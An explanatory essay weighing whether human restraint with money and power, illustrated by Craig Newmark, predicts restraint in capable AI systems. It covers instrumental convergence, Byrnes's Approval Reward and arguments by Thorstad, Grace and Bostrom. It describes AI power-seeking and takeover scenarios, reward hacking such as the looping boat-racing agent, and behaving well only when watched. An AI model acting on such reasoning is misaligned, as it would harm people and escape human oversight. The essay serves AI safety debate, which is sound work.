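# Does human restraint show that capable agents stop at enough, or only that evolution made us stop?

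## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Bounded accumulation means gathering a resource up to some amount and then stopping, even though more is available. Most people treat money, food and power this way, although more of each would serve almost any aim they have. Some philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers take this as evidence of how capable agents in general, including future AI systems, would behave. Others think it shows only how evolution shaped humans.

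Craig Newmark is a clear case of human restraint. In 1995 he was a programmer in San Francisco who emailed his friends a list of local events, and the list grew into Craigslist, the classified-ads website. By the end of 1998 he needed a business model. Bankers and venture capitalists urged him to charge for everything, but he charged only advertisers who were already paying too much for less effective adverts elsewhere, and left the rest of the site free. *Craigslist founder says his inspiration for donating $450 million started in Sunday school* (Lake, 2026) quotes Newmark's best estimate of what he turned down, around $11 billion. That figure is uncertain because it values a company he never built, but few people doubt that he could have had far more than he took. He still became rich, and by November 2026 he had given away $500 million (Lake, 2026, *Craigslist founder Craig Newmark has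 given away $500M*).

His choice bears on AI because companies are building systems that pursue goals over many steps, and some researchers fear that such systems will gather money, computing power and influence without limit. Newmark is intelligent and pursued his goals competently, yet he stopped. The fear is much less justified if capability and restraint tend to go together, but if his restraint depends on something particular to humans, it offers little reassurance about a machine that lacks it.

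### Instrumental convergence

The fear rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek resources, survival and power, because these help with almost any final goal. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else.

Omohundro (2008) introduced the idea with a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that money would also help, because it buys chess books and pays tutors. A robot that is good enough at planning would work out that money leads to better chess, without having to be given a liking for money. Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, such a robot would acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

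Nothing in this reasoning depends on chess, and Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, puts the general claim semi-formally. Let U be a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how well it meets the agent's goal, and let π be a policy, a plan of action. An agent that pursues U efficiently picks the policy with the highest expected utility:

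π* = argmax E[U | π]

We can divide all possible policies into those with some feature X, such as "acquire more resources", and those without it. X is instrumentally convergent if π* has that feature for the great majority of goals. Arbital suggests an admittedly arbitrary threshold of 90 percent of a large set of goals that a short computer program could describe. U need not mention X, just as a traveller can buy a plane ticket without valuing the ticket for its own sake.

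The claim is about most goals, so single exceptions do not refute it. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, even if doing so would serve most other goals. The claim is also about the best policy, and a policy can help without being the best. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but a $400 ticket does the same and leaves more money for everything else.

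Philosophers still argue over which goals belong on the list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague dispute the common view that a rational agent must protect its own goals from change. Resource gathering, Arbital's central example, is the one that human behaviour seems to contradict. People are the most versatile pursuers of goals yet observed, and money would help with nearly everything they care about, but most of them stop trying to get more.

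Newmark's case makes the puzzle harder, because his later projects could have used the money. He told Alli (2026), in *‘I don’t understand buying things for prestige or status’*, that he has committed $200 million to veterans and military families, and $11 billion would cover that commitment 55 times over. If he had reasoned like the chess robot, he might have taken the bankers' advice and given away the proceeds. But he did not yet have those projects in 1999, and charging everyone would have damaged his other goals, so maximizing revenue may not have been his best policy.

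Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it always predicts much. An agent's options often open up different opportunities, and we can't rank those options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Hardly any humans have had that chance, so most human restraint has occurred in situations where the thesis predicts less.

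### Three reasons for stopping

Suppose three anglers row back to the dock with ten trout each. The first has a full freezer and nobody to give fish to, so an eleventh trout is worth nothing to her. This is satiation, which means stopping because another unit has no value to the agent. The second would like more trout, but the evening is getting cold and he has a long drive home. He stops because of cost, which means that the drawbacks of getting another unit outweigh its value to the agent. The third would happily fish until midnight, but the law allows ten trout a person and a warden inspects the boats. She stops because of outside limits, which are the rivals, laws, norms and punishments that hold back an agent that would otherwise go on.

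The three catches look the same from the dock, but the anglers would respond differently if conditions changed. The man who minded the cold would stay out longer if he had a heated boat and a cabin by the lake, and the woman who feared a fine would keep fishing if the warden went home. The angler with the full freezer would row in at ten in either case.

The distinction matters for AI because the burdens of seeking more, and the outside limits on it, depend partly on an agent's circumstances, and a machine's may be quite unlike a person's. Much of what discourages people from seeking more (fatigue, boredom, a short working life) need not apply to software. Copying software is cheap, as Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence*, so a population of capable systems could grow quickly. A very capable system might also be hard to police. A system capable of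 satiation would still stop at enough, even if these burdens and limits were weaker.

Conscience complicates the scheme. Some anglers would keep to ten trout even with no warden nearby, because breaking the rule would trouble them. The rule came from outside, but they have internalised it, and under the definitions above they stop because of cost. A heated boat does not reduce that cost. An experiment that makes acquisition easier may therefore fail to lower the cost that was holding someone back, and its result will then look like satiation. How people internalise norms is disputed. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, describes one proposal, Approval Reward, a hypothesised innate human reward for being approved of by others or imagining their approval.

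An agent that values a resource only as a means is satiated only when its ends need no more of it, and a modest-sounding end can need a great deal. Arbital's example is a machine that tries to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. The machine would do better with a fortress around the button and stores of energy for repairs, and it is hard to say how large the fortress would have to be before another wall added nothing.

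Real people usually have several reasons at once. In an interview with the entrepreneur Eric Ries in LTSE's *Curated conversations*, Newmark says that private jets and fancy cars don't interest him, and that he already buys all the books he wants and has small homes in New York and San Francisco. That sounds like satiation, but he also remembers wincing at the decision and wondering whether he was cheating himself, which suggests that the extra billions still had some value to him. By his account, two lessons from Sunday school outweighed that value: treat people as you want to be treated, and know when enough is enough. Outside limits seem to have played little part, since the financiers were pushing him to take more. He was recalling all this about 25 years later and may not know which reason mattered most. We can't tell from his sparse website either, because any of them could have produced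 it.

### Two readings of human restraint

On the default reading, human restraint is evidence that capable agents in general tend toward restraint. If so, a person who wants a decent income but no empire is a typical intelligent agent, and anyone who predicts that AI will accumulate without limit has to explain why AI would differ. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) appeals to such people to argue that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it at all costs.

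On the contingency reading, people stop at enough because their ancestors lived under selection pressures that favoured stopping. Human restraint is then weak evidence about agents made without those pressures, and a machine with a different history would need another source of restraint. Byrnes holds a view of this kind. He expects ruthless AI systems in the future and thinks human restraint is what needs explaining.

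Both sides can accept every fact about Newmark. They disagree about how far those facts generalise, which depends on how an agent acquires restraint.

### What natural selection and gradient descent can shape

Natural selection works on a population whose members carry different variants of their genes. A variant whose carriers leave more surviving offspring than average becomes more common. In the simplest model, if a variant has share p in one generation, its share in the next is

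p × (w / w̄)

where w is the average number of surviving offspring of its carriers and w̄ is the average for the whole population.

Gradient descent works on a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. A training program runs the network on examples and measures its error, L. It then calculates how L would change if each parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

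new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters, η is the step size, and ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter. If engineers score the network by reward instead of error, the program moves the parameters up the slope instead of down.

Selection changes how common genes are according to how many surviving offspring their carriers leave, a standard that nobody chose. Gradient descent changes parameters according to a score that engineers choose. Both processes shape only what affects the score under the conditions in which they operate. If the carriers of a variant leave exactly the average number of offspring, w / w̄ equals 1 and selection doesn't change the variant's share. Likewise, if a parameter makes no difference to the error on the training examples, its slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it.

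Bales and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. Shields helped against the monsters, so the system learned to collect shields. When the researchers placed it somewhere without monsters, it kept collecting shields, even though this was now a waste of effort. If monsters were always present during training, "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" would have earned the same reward, so gradient descent would not have favored the rule with a stopping point.

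The same logic applies to animals. If food had never been plentiful, selection could not have favoured animals that stop eating. It could have done so if heavy animals had been easier prey. An engineer can likewise penalise surplus shields so that gradient descent can train restraint. Whether a process instils restraint depends in this respect on the conditions it ran under.

The comparison between natural selection and AI training is inexact in one respect, because people also learn during their lives. According to Byrnes, the brain has a built-in reward function, a rule that scores outcomes during learning: pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for dozens of items. Natural selection would then resemble the engineer who writes the reward function at least as much as it resembles gradient descent, and childhood would be the closer counterpart to AI training.

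Reinforcement learning is the AI method that comes closest to this picture. It trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The system attempts a task many times, without the designer specifying how to do it, and training adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. What it learns depends heavily on what the reward function counts. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game and steered in circles to keep collecting them instead of winning the race.

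Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, by contrast start by learning from human writing. Their developers first use gradient descent to train them to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of it. A model that does this well has to reproduce a good deal of how people reason and judge, including how they talk about having enough. Developers then train it further, commonly with reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this imitation of people explains why language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and he takes no position on whether the resemblance will last as they become more powerful. He expects agents that learn mainly by reinforcement to have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it in. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a preprint in which two prominent researchers, David Silver and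 Richard Sutton, propose moving in that direction, with rewards drawn from signals in the world instead of from human data. Such an agent would have no human example to follow. A language model that stops at enough may be copying people who did, in which case its restraint would add little to the evidence we already have from people.

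## The argument that restraint is the default

The idea that capable agents tend toward restraint has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, capability itself tends to bring restraint, so a more intelligent agent would be less likely to take everything within its reach. If true, this would be very reassuring about AI. On the weak version, the human example shows only that an agent can limit its pursuit of something useful for its goals. This is easier to defend, but it leaves open how often capable agents stop.

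### Whether capability brings restraint

Muehlhauser and Bostrom mention in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that some people have suggested a form of the strong version, in which advanced AI systems will be more moral than humans because they will be more intelligent. The suggestion has some appeal because people associate wisdom with simple tastes, and someone who thinks hard about what money is for may come to want less of it.

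The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns against relying on this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be very good at all of this and want only to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a superb planner might lack the faculty for understanding them. The strong version therefore needs a reason to think that this faculty comes with skill at planning.

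The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom says that some combinations of goal and intelligence may be hard to build. A looser form of the strong version could still be true if the systems that companies train tend to become more restrained as they become more capable. Thorstad leans toward this view. He accepts that a trained system may pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, but he expects such errors to become rarer and smaller as systems become more capable and meet a broader range of situations, much as they do in humans.

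Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation with a language model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It answered no and gave moral reasons.

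The answer shows that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody has pointed out the monstrous step. The model also learned from human writing, so its scruples may come from people rather than from its capability.

Data on humans also give little support to the strong version. If capability brought restraint, abler people should tend to stop sooner. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, very roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The higher earnings don't suggest that abler people stop sooner, but they don't rule it out, because abler people may be paid more per hour.

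### From useful to pursued at any cost

Thorstad's main argument needs only the weak version. He starts from Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, on which certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad thinks this wording runs together claims that need separate arguments, and that the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim still. He distinguishes three:

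- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as money and power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

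The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is an inference from what would help a goal to what an agent will do, but agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad says money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he would not abandon them for a large gain.

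In this example, Thorstad still has a use for the money and assumes he would get away with the robbery, so neither satiation nor outside limits explain his restraint. He holds back because the robbery would harm other things he values. The example therefore applies to an AI system only if the system also has strong enough values that compete with acquisition.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that people pursue their goals only to a limited degree. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, as most people do, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. He says most normal people find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing, and he does not think people hold back only because they expect to fail.

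He cites no evidence for that remark, and it would be hard to test, since almost nobody receives a realistic offer. Someone who finds an impossible prospect unappealing may have a settled preference against it or may never have thought seriously about it. People's reasons could also differ. One person might dread the work and the enemies, which a machine might not mind. Another might be satiated and have no use for the position.

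Human behaviour supports Goal Realization and a moderate form of Goal Pursuit. Bostrom observes that people usually seek far more than their basic biological needs require, partly for comfort and largely for status, mates, friends and influence. People are counterexamples only to the idea that something's usefulness is enough to make agents pursue it at any cost. One scrupulous philosopher is enough to refute that idea, but not to show that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false. Someone could still defend Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by adding a premise, such as that AI systems will care too little about human welfare to be restrained by it. Thorstad argues against that premise separately, and he concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

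The number of unrestrained agents also matters. Thorstad presents the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the case for catastrophe, in which only some misaligned systems need to seek power over humans in high-impact ways. If a single unrestrained system could do irreversible harm, restraint in the others would protect people only if those others, or humans, could stop it.

J. Dmitri Gallow, in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue, without appealing to scruples. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. This is also a case of stopping because of the downsides of pursuing more.

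Some people have told Gallow that these costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who predicts low costs is already assuming something about the machine's desires. His answer works well for boredom or lost leisure, which a machine may or may not mind, but less well for opportunity costs. For most goals, a machine that could acquire a great deal by spending a tiny fraction of its resources would give up little that it could have used to pursue the goal.

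Gallow also examines the thesis without using humans as evidence. He represents a superintelligence's desires as a utility function drawn at random from all the possible ones. He finds that the agent would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no similar lean toward acquiring resources. If he is right, rationality and an arbitrary goal are not enough to produce unlimited accumulation. But companies train systems for particular tasks rather than choosing goals at random, and more money or computing power would help with many of those tasks.

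### Agents that pass up opportunities

Thorstad and Gallow hold back because they value other things. Grace describes agents that may hold back because they don't pursue any single goal consistently. A utility maximizer always takes the action it expects to score highest on one fixed utility function, so for many goals it has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. Grace calls machines that push toward a goal without being utility maximizers "pseudo-agents". A pseudo-agent may bring about some outcome in many situations and still pass up an effective opportunity to do so.

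No physical system can do the computation that exact maximization requires, so every real agent is, strictly speaking, a pseudo-agent. Grace imagines a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat and continues through one that intelligently controls the windows. A system near the far end upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the culture and builds a vast mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees.

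She thinks useful systems could stay well short of that end. A household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without searching for new ways to make houses tidy. A more sophisticated system might make strategic plans for Walmart the way a person trying to make it profitable would, and never consider manipulating everybody's brains. Customers might prefer such systems. She notes, as minor, anecdotal evidence, that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

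Short time horizons could also limit accumulation. A player who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not leave the board to make a fortune for chess lessons. Grace adds that people often have goals that are years away but rarely a hundred years away, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems with very long-term goals. She gives no source for this claim about people.

The effect of a short horizon depends on how long acquisition takes. Suppose an agent can work on its goal now, or first spend T years gathering resources that will make it k times as successful. If each year of delay multiplies the value of success by γ, a number below 1, gathering first is better when

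k × γ^T > 1

For an agent with γ = 0.9, thirty years of gathering would be worthwhile only if it made the agent about 24 times as successful. One year would need to make it only about 11 percent more successful. An impatient agent may therefore show restraint only while acquisition is slow.

Grace says people might not be very far along her spectrum, but they "seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". Her example of ordinary restraint depends heavily on how hard a takeover would be. She wants some good romance but spends very little time trying to take over the universe, because that would take an absurd amount of effort. She thinks having the universe would help if she could get it effortlessly. She considers it an empirical question how much easier a takeover would be for an AI system, one the usual argument leaves unanswered. She concludes that existential risk from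 AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that a weak pseudo-agent could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But they expect people to want much harder things from AI, such as preventing all diseases. Competition would make some tasks harder still. Winning an election, for example, is more difficult against an opponent who already has a powerful AI system for placing advertisements. A system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't must find methods that people have not found. Jenner and Treutlein think most of those methods would include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating humans.

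On time horizons, they reply that people do have goals that stretch over a hundred years, and that a horizon of a few years would be enough anyway. If an AI system could take over the world within a year, takeover might be the most natural way to achieve a goal due in three years. They believe takeover would take less than a year, so they expect T in the formula above to be small.

This is a good reason to doubt that everyday pseudo-agents tell us much about systems that solve problems humanity can't. But it doesn't show that such systems would accumulate resources without limit. A project to prevent a disease might need laboratories and a large budget, but not every laboratory on Earth. Jenner and Treutlein also say that harmless routes to difficult objectives should exist, although nobody yet knows how to make a system take them. They expect catastrophic side effects from the most difficult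 objectives, such as ensuring that nobody ever builds a destructive AI, but admit that this expectation rests on fuzzy intuitions rather than precise quantitative arguments.

### The inference from humans to AI

Refuting the claim that useful things are always pursued without limit takes only examples of people who stop. Predicting that AI systems will stop takes more:

1. Humans are highly capable at pursuing goals.
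2. Most humans stop gathering resources and power at some point, although more would serve their goals.
3. They stop because of something that capable agents in general share, and not because of something peculiar to humans.
4. Advanced AI systems will share that feature, and it will have the same effect in their circumstances.
5. Therefore, advanced AI systems will probably stop too.

Premise 1, that humans are highly capable, is true relative to other animals, but much of that capability belongs to societies. Grace contrasts Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can get drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes most of his power to other people's discoveries and cooperation. A person who doesn't seize a continent may be unable to. If so, we learn little about what they would do with more ability.

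Premise 2, that most humans stop, fits individuals better than groups. A shopkeeper may retire with enough while her state keeps seeking territory or influence. Grace points out that corporations also seek power, and have abilities far beyond any individual's. She uses them to support the case against catastrophe, since these goal-directed organizations have caused problems without destroying humanity. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation consists of relatively few people who coordinate imperfectly, so it can't increase its abilities as far as AI systems might. A corporation contained by other institutions also doesn't show that capable agents stop at enough, because its limits come from outside.

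The main dispute is over premise 3, that people stop for reasons capable agents share. Bostrom rejects a related inference, that because so much human accumulation serves social ends such as status, a superintelligence with no social rivals would want only modest resources, perhaps enough computing power to run its own mind. He calls this "entirely unwarranted". With mature technology, he argues, almost any goal could use more matter and energy, whether to think faster and for longer, to create new lives or to build backups and defences. Acquiring them would also take little effort. Launching a single spacecraft that could copy itself might begin the settlement of a large part of the observable universe.

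Bostrom expects agents to stop acquiring resources when they lack the technology to gather them with little effort or to turn them into something useful, or when they face competitors of similar power. Almost every human who has ever lived has been in both situations. His account therefore predicts a good deal of human restraint without assuming that capable agents are restrained by nature.

Satiation would be a more general reason to stop, but a modest goal does not guarantee it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check its count. Suppose it begins with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.0009 to its probability of success and the second adds 0.00009. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so an agent that maximizes expected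 utility stops only when the drawbacks of another check outweigh the gain. A person would count twice and stop. Grace's pseudo-agents might do the same, but it is unclear whether they would continue to do so as developers gave them harder tasks.

If scruples hold people back, it matters where those scruples come from. Byrnes, and separately the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, trace such features of human motivation to natural selection. If they are right, only creatures with a history like ours would have these features.

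Premise 4, that AI systems will share the relevant feature, is most plausible for systems that learn from people. Grace observes that AI systems have learned to generate human faces with very few errors, whereas a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She thinks people make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values from memory, and that AI systems might learn those values from examples as well as they learned faces. Jenner and Treutlein answer that making more examples of a familiar kind is different from achieving something beyond any example. When a program searches for the image that a face-recognising network scores as most face-like, the result is not a face. Similarly, a system under strong pressure to score well on a learned version of human values might end up with something people would not recognise as their values.

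AI systems could share human values and still face different circumstances. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes modern AI systems as still unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures. If outside limits like these account for part of human restraint, AI systems will lack that part unless people build similar limits around them.

### One species with one history

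Even if all the premises held for humans, one could object that the sample is too small. Billions of people stop at enough, but they inherited their brains from the same ancestors, so they are not independent cases. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds would be very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

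A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that some unknown fraction of the possible kinds of capable agent is restrained, and that at the outset every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After we have observed n kinds, of which s were restrained, the probability that the next kind will be restrained is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no observations, the probability that the next kind of capable agent is restrained is 1/2. If humanity counts as one kind and we call it restrained, the probability rises to 2/3. If each of eight billion people counted as an independent kind and all were restrained, it would be almost 1. The starting assumption is arbitrary, so 2/3 is not a reliable estimate. But one species should change our expectations only modestly, however many members it has.

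Thorstad rejects the related idea that an agent with decent values is lucky to have them. The idea comes from a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who considered the ways of shuffling rewards among possible outcomes and proved that, under most of them, keeping more options open tends to be best. An agent willing to shut down might therefore seem to have its values by luck. Thorstad replies with the choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but he doesn't believe he could easily have had those values, even with different parents, genes and upbringing.

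Thorstad is probably right that he does not owe his own good values to luck. But any child of different parents would still have had a human brain and almost certainly a childhood among people. His example therefore shows that decent values are common across human lives, not that they would arise outside them. Thorstad adds that a superintelligence with a fair capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training would not owe its good values to luck either. That is a prediction about training that only evidence from trained systems can confirm.

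The best reply to the sample-size objection is that humans are the only highly capable agents anyone has observed at length. We have thousands of years of records of what people do with wealth and power. Claims about all possible minds rest on theory, and a theory that predicted unlimited accumulation by every capable agent would already be wrong about humans.

We can also learn what causes restraint by studying a single species, because its members differ and their circumstances change. Some people suddenly become rich, some escape the laws and rivals that held them back, and some suffer damage to a particular part of the brain. If their restraint disappears after one of these changes, we learn what it depended on and can ask whether an AI system would have the same thing.

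## The argument that natural selection put restraint into humans

For human restraint to be weak evidence about AI, it must depend on something that humans have and AI systems may lack. Steven Byrnes has proposed what that is and how it works in the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the other half of the case, that a capable agent would by default keep accumulating.

### How Approval Reward would work

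In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (December 2025), Byrnes tries to explain why people are mostly not as ruthless as he expects future AI systems to be. He attributes this to Approval Reward, the part of the brain's reward function that responds to how others feel about us.

The reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. When Anna talks to Zoe, she feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if Zoe seems unhappy. Anna therefore comes to want Zoe to like her and what she is doing.

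The reward then generalises to cases where Zoe is absent and Anna only imagines her reaction. Suppose Anna is the treasurer of a tennis club and could take $50 a month without anyone noticing. When she considers it, she imagines Zoe finding out and feels ashamed. Leaving the money alone immediately feels better, although nobody will ever praise her for it. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward probably fires thousands of times a day, often when nobody else is around. It leads people to adopt the norms of those they admire, take pride in following them, and shun or punish people who break them.

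An engineer could not get this result just by rewarding a robot for good behaviour. Byrnes imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices the robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following rules, which would give it no reason to follow them when nobody is watching. Approval Reward responds instead to a person's own thoughts, so Anna feels worse for planning the theft even if her plan is perfect.

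This would also affect which long-term plans people consider. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually gets an immediate reward, pride in saving, that outweighs the unpleasantness. A plan that nobody they admire would respect offers no such reward, however well it might work. His example is earning to give, or taking a higher-paid job to donate the money. He says most people who hear about it assume that the donor really wants the perks and status. If he is right, people may ignore many effective routes to money and power because the early steps would bring them no approval.

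People also have desires about their desires, as when someone craves candy and wishes she didn't. Byrnes thinks such wishes come mostly from Approval Reward, because we want the desires that our friends and idols would admire if they could read our minds. A person who admires frugal people, for example, may try to want less. An agent without Approval Reward would normally want to keep its desires. If it wanted money, it would want to go on wanting money, since that would help it get more.

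However, Approval Reward can encourage people to take more as well as to stop at enough. Byrnes says it also produces status-seeking, and someone whose friends admire yachts would feel proud of buying one. It could explain why Craig Newmark's Sunday school lessons stayed with him, but if he had admired the bankers, it could equally have led him to follow their advice. The theory explains restraint only when someone admires people who disapprove of taking more, or of the ways to get it.

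### Why selection might have favoured it

In a small group, people do better when others like having them around and support their plans. A perfect planner could get these benefits without enjoying approval, by seeking goodwill only when it was useful. Byrnes thinks humans are not good enough planners for this. People who want approval for its own sake will behave well even when they haven't worked out the advantage or can't be bothered to. Byrnes compares this with pain. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know the consequences.

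This explanation counts against the idea that capability brings restraint. If selection gave humans a desire for approval to make up for poor planning, a better planner would need that desire less.

Byrnes's account of the neuroscience is still a hypothesis. He attributes Approval Reward to a circuit centred on a few cell groups in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger. As far as he knows, nobody has identified those cells yet. The main support for the theory is that it would explain a wide range of familiar behaviour, but other theories also explain much of it.

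*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival theory, in which people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to norms. These lead them to detect the rules around them, follow those rules and punish anyone who breaks them. Anna might then leave the club's money alone because she has absorbed a rule against stealing, without any reward from imagined approval. The contingency reading could still hold under this theory, because an AI system would not inherit the dedicated mechanisms either. The reading would be weaker if children learned norms with general-purpose abilities, since an AI system might then learn them much as children do.

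Readers have also questioned whether approval can explain as much as Byrnes claims. One objected that approval might keep people punishing norm-breakers but could not have started the practice. Carol, for example, can impress her friends by punishing a liar only if they already see punishing liars as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment begins with ordinary conflicts, in which one person makes another's life worse, and that people later learn to use it to show what they value. He admitted he had not worked out part of this mechanism in detail.

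Another reader asked why sociopaths, who in Byrnes's view have very weak Approval Reward, often still seek dominance or prestige. Byrnes answered that people seek prestige mainly because of Approval Reward, but seek dominance mainly because of a different social drive, which he had not studied much. So on his account, selection gave humans a desire for power as well as a source of restraint.

### Which AI systems would have it

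Byrnes assesses different kinds of AI separately. He argues that reinforcement learning agents would have Approval Reward only if programmers wrote it in, which nobody knows how to do. Almost all the reward functions in the research literature score outward behaviour instead of thoughts. He adds that even an exact copy of the human version might work differently in a machine that had not grown up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Competition could also discourage companies from trying.

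He thinks the usual assumptions about idealised rational agents rule out Approval Reward. Such an agent would change what it wants only if the change helped it get what it already wants. This model has no obvious place for someone who craves candy, wishes she didn't, and endorses that wish over the craving.

Language models show signs of Approval Reward because they imitate people, and some researchers see this as a reason for hope. Others think the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human.

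Byrnes explains why in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks an AI system that could found and run innovative companies for years would have only two practical ways of finding actions that work. It can copy what skilled people would do, which also gives it some of their scruples, or it can search for whatever actions would achieve its goals, which gives it no scruples unless someone builds them in. He believes copying can't take a system far beyond existing human knowledge, so developers will eventually rely on search, either by changing language models or by replacing them.

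One commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a model that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it learned to plan. Humans invent things without being ruthless, and a good enough imitation might do the same. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models work in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make real progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks this would have to depend on results, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. His answer is plausible for very long periods, but it leaves open how a model would behave in its first years of planning.

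Byrnes also doubts that Approval Reward would reliably restrain a very powerful AI system even if programmers managed to build it in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that when he is tempted to say something false, he pictures himself getting caught and feels ashamed. A system far more capable than the people around it might make plans in which getting caught was hardly conceivable, and its restraint might then disappear. If it craved admiration, it might even brainwash people into admiring it.

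He also gives reasons to think that restraint could survive. People sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character to win its approval. He worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is comfortable annoying people when he is confident that he is right. This suggests that he cares about being honest, not only about what others would think if they caught him. He concludes that such motives can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

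### A desire that never runs out

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from examples of human desires, without relying on any theory of the brain. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once she can breathe, she stops worrying about oxygen and doesn't fill her house with canisters. Her desire for wealth is harder to satisfy, and she might keep improving the world for as long as she saw easy ways to do it. They conclude that if even one of an agent's desires is insatiable, so are its desires as a whole.

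They expect an AI system to have many complicated preferences, at least one of which would probably be hard or impossible to satisfy fully. Uncertainty could also keep a system from stopping, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips, and so could a wish to protect something forever. An AI system that wanted only to paint one car red could go on checking the colour and building defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue.

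An invented example shows how much follows from this. Suppose an agent gets this much value from x units of a resource:

V(x) = min(x, 10) + 0.01x

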